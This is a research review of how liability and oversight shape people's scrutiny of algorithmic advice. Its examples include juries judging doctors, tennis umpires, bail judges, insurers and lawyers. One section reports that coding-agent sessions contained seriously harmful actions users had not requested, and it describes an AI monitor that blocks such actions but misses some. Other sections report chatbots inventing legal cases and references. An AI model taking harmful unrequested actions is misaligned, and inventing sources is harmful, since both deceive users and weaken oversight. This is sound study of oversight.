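| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the 2020 American ratings, a doctor who gave a particular dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, and giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points. By 2023 these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. The question's wording also changed slightly, so attitudes to AI may not explain the whole drop.

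The ratings in the table show what a doctor who doubts the AI could gain or lose by overriding it. Overriding the AI did not reliably make the doctor look more reasonable in any of the four samples. When the AI recommended the standard dose, overriding it lowered her rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, giving the standard dose instead lowered her rating by 0.54 points in 2020 and made no reliable difference in the later samples.

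These ratings apply only after a patient has come to harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the doctor also has to consider how likely harm is. If accepting the advice would harm 20% of such patients and overriding it would harm 5%, overriding is legally safer unless a jury is more than four times as likely to hold her liable for harm after overriding as for harm after accepting.

### Two incentives for radiologists

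In experiments about radiologists, participants gave verdicts instead of ratings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
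|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

These verdicts create one incentive for scans that the AI flags and another for scans that it clears. Suppose a radiologist working without AI orders follow-up tests whenever she puts the risk of a bleed above 1%, because she fears a lawsuit. If she misses a bleed on a scan that the AI flagged, she is about a third more likely to lose in court than if she had worked without AI. By the same reasoning, she should order tests for flagged scans whenever the risk is above 0.75%. She will override fewer flags, including wrong ones, so patients will undergo unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong,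 this will be used against you".

A radiologist faces less legal risk for missing a bleed on a scan that the AI cleared. The drop from 56% to 50% is small enough to be chance, but the drop to 33% is not. If jurors know the AI's error rate, she is about 40% less likely to lose the case over a bleed that the AI also missed than over one she missed working alone. This protects radiologists from jurors who expect perfection, but it also weakens their legal incentive to look for what the AI overlooked. Hospitals want a person to read the scan largely to catch those misses.

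Jurors also respond to signs of effort. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 study in which 282 mock jurors considered a similar case where the AI had flagged the bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% found she had failed in her duty of care. When she read it both before and after seeing the flag, 53% did. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, but a log of two readings doesn't prove that she looked carefully during either. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help her when the AI also misses the bleed.

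### Sharing liability with the AI's maker

Lawmakers can also make the company that built the AI pay for some of the damage. The European Union extended its product liability rules to software in October 2024, but dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025. Obidzinski and Oytana ask when sharing liability this way would improve decisions.

In the model, a company decides how accurate to make its AI and sells it to a user, such as a doctor. When the AI indicates that a patient has a disease, the doctor treats the patient unless she finds out that treatment would be useless. Finding out takes effort. If the AI is wrong, treating the patient does damage.

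Suppose this damage is $10,000, the AI is wrong in 10% of the cases where it indicates disease, and treatment would be useless for half of patients even if they had the disease. Learning this for certain would avoid an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $500 in damage per case. Let *e* be the chance that she learns it, and let the effort cost her $500 × *e*². If she is liable for all the damage, she chooses *e* = 0.5, where a little more effort would cost as much as it saves. Her effort falls if she pays only part of the damage or overrates the AI:

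| Doctor's share of the damage | She believes the AI is wrong in 10% of cases | She believes it is wrong in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.10 |

For a given AI, sharing liability therefore reduces the doctor's effort. Obidzinski and Oytana show that the doctor should bear full liability if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. She then makes the right amount of effort. She will also pay more for a more accurate AI because it reduces the damages she has to pay, so the company invests the right amount in accuracy.

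This no longer holds when she overrates the AI, because the company profits from the accuracy she perceives. If each real improvement seems larger to her than it is, the company invests too much in accuracy. Making the company pay part of the damage reduces this overinvestment, and the less accurate AI gives her more reason to make an effort. If that effect outweighs the drop in her effort from bearing less of the damage, sharing liability increases her effort. If improvements seem smaller to her than they are, the company invests too little, and sharing liability may or may not help.

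A regulator would struggle to apply this result because it depends on how users' beliefs change as the AI improves. Users can trust an AI too little or too much. The students in Skitka's study underrated their aid, while people answering questions about films trusted theirs far too much.

### When liability makes users check

Buyers may also be unable to tell how much a company has invested in accuracy. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies that case. A user, such as an engineer with an AI-generated design, can go ahead with a risky project or play safe and get nothing. In the paper's numerical illustration, a successful project is worth 4 to her. Without advice, 30% of projects would turn out badly, each doing harm of 20 to other people and 4 to her reputation. The AI's advice is sometimes unreliable, meaning no better than a coin toss. She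 can run a check for 0.2 that exposes unreliable advice 80% of the time, in which case she can play safe.

The table shows her average payoff once the AI has recommended going ahead, before subtracting what she paid for the AI.

| AI error rate | Who pays for harm | She goes ahead unchecked | She checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | User | 2.91 | 3.10 |
| 10% | AI's maker | 3.82 | 3.28 |
| 2% | User | 3.79 | 3.67 |
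| 2% | AI's maker | 3.97 | 3.70 |

If she is liable, she checks when the AI's error rate is between about 5% and 43%. Above that range she takes the safe option whatever the AI recommends, and below it she follows the recommendation unchecked. If the maker is liable, she never checks, because the risk to her reputation is too small to make checking worthwhile. If more of her reputation were at stake, she might check even when someone else pays for the harm.

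But if the user is liable, the maker has no reason to improve the AI, because the user can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the user liable can be better overall only if it leads her to check, and even then it may not be. In their illustration, user liability is the better rule only when the AI's initial error rate is above about 17%. If the AI starts at 10%, a liable maker reduces its error rate to about 5.4%, and users stop checking. Harm then occurs in 1.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% when liable users check. The total benefit is still higher under maker liability, because users go ahead with more good projects and save the effort of checking, so the fall in scrutiny is efficient by this standard.

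A third rule makes the user liable unless she has checked. With the same numbers, she keeps checking until the error rate falls to about 2.3%. But if a court can verify only that she checked, and not what she found, she goes ahead even after finding that the advice is unreliable, because the maker then has to pay for any harm. She does the work of checking, but the results never change her decision. The jurors who were more lenient after a second reading seem to apply an informal version of this rule, which could encourage the same behaviour.

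### From verdicts to conduct

None of the mock-jury experiments observed a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI. Each juror read a short summary and answered without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though the verdict lawyers expect influences the settlement. Many errors never lead to a claim, and insurance often covers the damages when they do, so a doctor's incentive may be much weaker than one would expect from a 75% chance of losing.

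Doctors also respond to the verdicts they expect, which may differ from those jurors would give. Legal scholars expected juries to punish doctors for accepting unusual AI advice. A doctor with the same expectation would override such advice to protect herself, even though the experiments found that overriding it gave no protection. But the liability models assume that users know their chances and weigh them correctly.

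Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's information too little weight, but they were diagnosing past patients and couldn't be sued for mistakes. They might follow the AI more closely if they could be sued for missing a bleed, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

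## Studies of umpires and judges before and after algorithms

Natural experiments can show how people behave when their decisions have real consequences. In a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a new law or machine, affects some decisions and not others. The simplest kind compares the same people's conduct before and after the change, but other things may have changed at the same time. To account for this, researchers can subtract the change in an unaffected group over the same period. They can also compare cases on either side of a cut-off. For example, defendants with risk scores of 13 and 14 are much alike, so if only those scoring 13 or less are recommended for release, a sharp difference in release rates between the two scores probably comes from the recommendation.

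Economists have used these methods to study tennis umpires and criminal court judges. A machine can overrule the umpires after they decide, while the judges see an algorithm's advice before they decide.

### Tennis umpires under review

In March 2006, the men's professional tennis tour began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, tracks the ball and calculates where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. When a player challenged a call, a large screen showed Hawk-Eye's result to the whole stadium, and that result replaced the umpire's call.

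Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared 109 matches played without this review and 589 played with it. Hawk-Eye was already tracking balls for television, so they could also measure umpires' mistakes before review was introduced. They inferred the umpires' original calls from how each point continued and from records of challenges. The table shows how often umpires were wrong, and how that changed with review after adjusting for shot difficulty and match type.

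| Balls | Wrong calls before review | Change with review |
|---|---|---|
| All shots within 100 mm of the line | 13.6% | −1.1 points (could be chance) |
| Serves within 100 mm | 13.7% | None |
| Other shots within 100 mm | 13.6% | −2.3 points |
| Serves within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 points |
| Other shots within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 points (could be chance) |

The first row shows the study's headline result, a fall of about 8% in mistakes on close calls. Balls that landed between 20 and 100 mm from the line provide better evidence that umpires tried harder. Mistakes on these fell by about two percentage points, for both serves and other shots. If umpires made fewer mistakes because they paid closer attention, they had some capacity for control that they weren't using before.

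After review was introduced, umpires mainly changed which mistakes they made on the closest balls. They called 49% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", up from 42.8%, although the share that landed in barely changed. Their error rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.5 percentage points.

The rules gave umpires a reason to prefer calling balls in. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges, the player wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops a rally that can't be resumed, so the umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it, often infuriating one of the players. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and the shift took over a year to develop fully.

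This may explain why calls on the closest serves got worse. Umpires know roughly where a serve will land and were probably already watching as closely as they could. If they couldn't see any better, leaning towards "in" would mainly replace wrong "out" calls with wrong "in" calls, and here it added more mistakes than it removed.

### The cost of being overruled

Review also gives an umpire a reason to relax, because the machine will correct some of the mistakes. Suppose a wrong call that stands costs an umpire 1 unit of discomfort. With review, players challenge a share *r* of wrong calls, and being overruled costs the umpire *s*. The average cost of a wrong call is then

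(1 − *r*) + *rs*

which is greater than 1 only if *s* is greater than 1. An umpire who cared only about the final score would have an *s* of zero and less reason to concentrate than before.

Almog and colleagues estimated *s* from umpires' calls, using a model in which paying attention takes effort. For wrong "out" calls, *s* is 1.37 and *r* is 45%, so the average penalty rises to 1.17. For wrong "in" calls, *s* is 0.90 and *r* is 42%, so the average penalty stays about the same, at 0.96. These figures imply that an umpire who used to call a ball out when more than 50% sure would now need to be about 55% sure. Like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the umpire changes a decision without changing any belief about the facts.

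Almog and colleagues infer that being publicly overruled has a psychological cost, which probably includes shame and embarrassment. The tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years, so fear for their careers is less likely to explain it. But the estimated cost, *s*, also includes the trouble of arguing with an angry player, and the model can't separate that trouble from embarrassment.

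The matches without review come from only seven tournaments. The study excluded clay courts, where umpires could already inspect the mark the ball left, and it had no adequate comparison group. Anything else that changed umpires' calls between 2005 and 2008 could therefore have affected the results, although the pool of umpires and their training stayed much the same.

Review does not always make officials more careful. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maximilian Margolin, Marko Reimer and Daniel Schaupp, which found that inexperienced football referees relied on real-time feedback to correct wrong initial decisions.

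Daniel Martin, one of the tennis researchers, points out in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that players got better final decisions even where umpires got worse. If umpires are wrong on 12.5% of close calls and players successfully challenge about 43% of those errors, about 7% of close calls remain wrong. That is roughly half the rate before review, and most of the improvement comes from the machine's corrections.

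### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for non-violent drug, theft and fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, the judge receives a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, or for a short jail term instead of prison, but can ignore it.

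*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines the state's sentencing records from the years around the change. Defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although they followed it in only 44% of cases.

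The gap at the cut-off may have arisen because judges became more lenient towards people with the recommendation, or because they became harsher towards people without it. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after 2002. Overall incarceration among eligible defendants did not change, so judges seem to have done both. They found no robust evidence that this led to fewer new crimes.

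Many of the overrides reflected a different aim, leniency towards young defendants. Judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Young people reoffend more, so their age raises their risk scores, but courts have long treated them as less culpable. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict compliance with the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

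A year earlier, Virginia had introduced another score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Yet afterwards, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects a lenient judge, who can point to it if the offender commits another crime. Several judges told them the same.

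These before-and-after results depend on the assumption that, without the scores, sentences for eligible and ineligible defendants would have followed the same trend. That assumption could be wrong if prosecutors changed whom they charged with what. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this in the number of cases, and the sentencing trends had been similar before the scores were introduced. About 30% of the defendants who appeared eligible for the non-violent score never received one, which would have reduced its measured effect.

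### A recommendation without new information

Judges in Virginia received the score and the recommendation together, so they could have been responding to either. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effects using a change in Kentucky's bail system. Soon after an arrest, a court officer phones a judge and describes the case, and the judge sets bail within minutes. The officer could already tell the judge whether a simple points-based algorithm rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

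The data cover about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

The main threat to this result is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some may have been responding to a rating they hadn't heard before. Albright used the two cut-offs in the scoring system to estimate how much this mattered.

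| Cut-off | What differs across it after the law | Gap in lenient bail before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high risk | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, so Albright infers that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. At the upper cut-off, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Up to 1.6 points of that growth could have come from judges hearing risk levels they had not heard before, which leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

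As another check, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had none of the risk factors in the algorithm. A judge would hardly need a rating to see that they were low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that judges followed a recommendation that told them nothing new about the defendant because it made a mistake less damaging to them personally. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can tell when a judge jails someone who would have behaved. A recommendation to release lets the judge and the legislature share the blame for the visible kind of mistake.

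Suppose half of the people who must post money stay in jail because they can't pay, and the judge feels 1 unit of guilt for each of them. Requiring money then causes her an average of 0.5 units of guilt. If a crime after a lenient decision brings her blame that she finds as bad as 4 units of guilt, she requires money whenever she thinks the risk of such a crime is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 2 units, that threshold doubles to 25%. She now releases a defendant with a 20% risk without requiring money, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

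Albright's results fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have felt that they should do what the legislature wanted, or found it easier not to give a reason for an override. The results do show that when people follow AI advice more often, they don't necessarily find it more informative.

Setting bail more leniently also doesn't necessarily lead to more people being released. A policy brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The effect on incarceration may have been small partly because some defendants who no longer had to post money could have afforded it.

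Elections provide further evidence that the consequences of a mistake affect how judges use algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made judges defer more to the algorithm but did not clearly improve their decisions, since misconduct by defendants before trial changed little.

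### When judges override

The studies in Virginia and Kentucky show that advice changes judges' decisions, but they don't show whether judges are right to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) study this question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report with the defendant's risk scores, the recommendation and other details. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

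A judge's decisions can lead to less misconduct by defendants than the algorithm's would simply because the judge jails more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

To answer that, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. Repeating this for different score cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have done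 at each judge's release rate.

By this measure, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. But the other 10% did better than the algorithm, so letting skilled judges override it has some value.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so override rates did not show which judges were skilled. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less skilled put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested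 for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The results were similar with several ways of drawing the extrapolation line, which helps because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants.

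They also assume that judges care only about preventing misconduct, so a judge who releases a young defendant out of mercy would look unskilled. This assumption would be a serious problem in Virginia, where sentencing has several legitimate aims. It is less serious here because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across defendants' ages and races and across kinds of misconduct.

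### Machines that advise and machines that review

The two settings give people different incentives for scrutiny.

| | Tennis umpires | Judges with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Order of decisions | Umpire calls, then the machine may overrule | Algorithm advises, then the judge decides |
| Mistakes that others can see | Both kinds, within moments of a challenge | Mainly releases that end in misconduct, often much later |
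| Cost to the decision-maker | Embarrassment and arguments | Public criticism and, for elected judges, lost votes |
| Cost to other people | A player may lose a point | A defendant may lose their freedom, or someone may become a victim of crime |

Judges can save effort by copying an algorithm's recommendation, but umpires can't copy the machine because they see its answer only after making the call. Copying may also be safer for judges. If following a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a later crime, a judge has less reason to search the file for signs of danger. The studies in Virginia, Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city did not measure how carefully judges read the files, so they don't show whether effort fell. Mock-jury experiments suggest that advice can give doctors similar protection, but they measured jurors' opinions, not doctors' conduct.

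Hawk-Eye also calls tennis balls much more accurately than a risk score predicts reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction model for Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Everyone accepts that the umpire was wrong when Hawk-Eye contradicts a call, but a judge who departs from a risk score may have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, and nobody can determine on the spot who was right.

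An algorithm could still review bail decisions instead of advising judges on them. In Kellogg Insight's account of the tennis study, David Almog suggests that judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn their decisions to release. If the algorithm reviewed only releases, a judge could avoid being overruled by jailing everyone who seemed doubtful, much as umpires avoided trouble by calling doubtful balls in.

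## Usage logs, court records and workplace reports

Few workplaces that adopt AI have a cut-off score or an unaffected group that researchers could use for comparison, but their software logs approvals, and some of their mistakes end up in court. These records cover real work on a larger scale than any experiment. However, trends in them rarely have a single explanation, because incentives, users, tasks and AI quality all changed over the same few years. The records also capture failures more often than successes. For example, a judge's written decision may mention a lawyer who filed an invented case, but there is no public record of lawyers who deleted one from a draft.

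### Approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until recently, it asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Each request is a piece of AI advice that the user can accept or reject. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

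Many users had also arranged to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, meaning that people who see harmless requests all day stop reading them. Another possibility is that users now supervise by letting the agent work and intervening when something looks wrong, rather than by approving each step.

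Anthropic's own figures give some support to the idea that users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. People who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

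Part of that rise may occur because users who switch off approval requests can no longer object by rejecting them, though. Suppose a developer objects to something in 10% of turns. While she approves each step, she might reject a request in half of those turns and interrupt in the other half, so her interruption rate is 5%. If she then switches the requests off, she can only object by interrupting, and her rate doubles to 10% although she catches as many problems as before. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, which give them more to object to. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten. Anthropic adds that automatic approval may have increased partly because users adjust the default settings to their preferences as they learn the product.

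Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The checking rule would predict a higher rejection rate for plans than for permission requests, because a bad plan can waste hours of work, while nearly every permission request is for a routine command. The comparison is loose, since users may often reject a plan to ask for changes rather than because they found a mistake. Still, the rejection rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that users have lost all will to judge the agent's work.

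Anthropic planted a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through each session of a coding study, to test whether people would catch it. A research company had recruited the 1,053 paid testers without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the ones that look harmful, and it blocked 89% of them.

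The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing from a destructive command and had little reason to look closely. In the checking rule, *v* was close to zero. The 13.6% measures exercised control under very weak incentives, and a developer whose own database was at risk might do much better.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would learning that dangerous requests are rare. A tester who starts out treating every possible rate of dangerous requests as equally likely should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at one in seven after five harmless requests, and at one in 52 after 50. Reading the next request is then worth about a seventh as much to her as it was after five.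 Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker than others to click "approve" from the beginning.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all of his own coding but reviews each step when the work touches other teams. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work and would look worse even if people reviewed as well as the software did.

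Anthropic produced or commissioned all of these figures, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In an early test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the software let 17% through. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Later approval rates will be hard to compare with the 97%, because users will see far fewer requests, and those they do see will more often follow a run of actions that the software has blocked.

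### Insurance denials

Usage logs don't show what an employer demands of its staff. Lawsuits and leaked documents sometimes do, although they usually give one side's account.

The Cigna records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained are unusually informative about scrutiny because they show an average of 1.2 seconds per denial, which is too short to read a file. The doctors could have reviewed a few cases carefully. If they had spent a full minute on one case in every hundred, they would have had 0.6 seconds left for each of the others. But they can't have examined most of the cases individually. Patients have sued Cigna over the system, known as PxDx, and the company was still fighting the case as of September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health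 insurers.

The UnitedHealth case concerns pressure to agree with an algorithm. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and forecasts how many days of care they will need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that the company relied on the algorithm to cut off care that patients needed.

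The most relevant evidence is a 2023 target for naviHealth staff. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal company documents set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's forecast, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload of 50 such patients, or 1,000 days of care, an employee could add ten days in total, and would have to shorten other patients' stays to add any more.

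Under a target like that, an employee may be penalized for overriding a forecast that is too short, much like McLaughlin and Spiess's judge, who fears going against a recommendation. Paying the employee to read more carefully wouldn't help unless the company also relaxed the target. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage, and no court has yet ruled on how the company used it.

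The complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that makes 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The 90% figure is often reported as the algorithm's error rate, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be far lower.

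Figures for all of Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, narrow the range a little. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one denial in ten. Reversal rates are also high beyond naviHealth. When federal investigators looked at appeals over stays in skilled nursing homes, about 95% overall had ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed.

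In February 2025 the judge let the families' breach-of-contract claims go ahead. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected. By September 2026 the court had not decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other patients. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

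### Fake citations in court

Courts have clearly found that some lawyers filed AI work without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers produced what they said were copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

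Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions like this in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. With some exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

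Most of these cases did not end in severe punishment for a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. Of the 587 that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. In 158, the lawyer's side had to pay a penalty or legal fees, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

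Courts can punish repeated misconduct much more severely. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. More fake citations appeared after the court's warnings. The judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

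An ordinary fine gives a lawyer little reason to check a draft for fake cases. Suppose a draft has a 2% chance of containing one, someone notices half of the fakes that are filed, and courts fine a quarter of the lawyers caught $3,000. The average fine for skipping the check is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $3,000 = $7.50, which buys very little of a lawyer's time. If the prospect of being caught does make lawyers check, it is probably because they fear for their reputation, their clients or their licence.

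The number of cases can't show whether lawyers have become more careful, because it depends on how many filings use AI, how often the AI invents a citation, how many of the fakes lawyers catch, and how many of the rest a court notices and writes about. The hypothetical figures below show how these factors can combine. In every row, courts notice and discuss half of the fakes that lawyers file.

| Situation | Filings that use AI | Drafts with a fake citation | Fakes that lawyers catch | Recorded cases |
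|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 80% | 200 |
| More use, more checking | 300,000 | 2% | 90% | 300 |
| More use, better AI, less checking | 300,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 300 |
| More use, much better AI, less checking | 300,000 | 0.25% | 60% | 150 |

The count rises equally in the second and third rows, although lawyers check more in one and less in the other. In the last row, the count falls even though lawyers check less.

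The real count grew quickly and then seemed to fall. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI. This is plausible, since an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* found that newer models almost never invent them. An unchecked brief may now contain a subtler error that a court is less likely to notice, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

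The fall may also be smaller than it looks. Robert's figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases, including 117 from the unfinished fourth quarter, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 older decisions since then. He may also find more from the middle of 2026.

These numbers also don't show whether sanctions deter careless filing, because fines, publicity and better models all arrived together. Comparing strict courts with lenient ones would help only if both were equally likely to notice and write about fake citations, but a judge who punishes fake citations harshly may also look harder for them.

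### Research papers and the STOC video

Research papers allow a better measurement because an auditor can check every reference in a large sample without waiting for a complaint. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University tested 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers. The share of papers with a suspicious reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspicious references and confirmed that about 86% were fictitious. Yian Yin's *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a larger audit, covered 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

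These are rates per paper, so growth in the number of papers can't explain the rise, but growth in the use of AI could. According to UA.News, Topaz has cautioned that fabricated references have increased since 2023, probably because of the wider use of language models, including older ones. If the share of authors who use AI triples and they check as carefully as before, the share of papers with fake references also triples. A fake reference is good evidence that nobody opened the source, but a reference can be correct even if nobody opened it.

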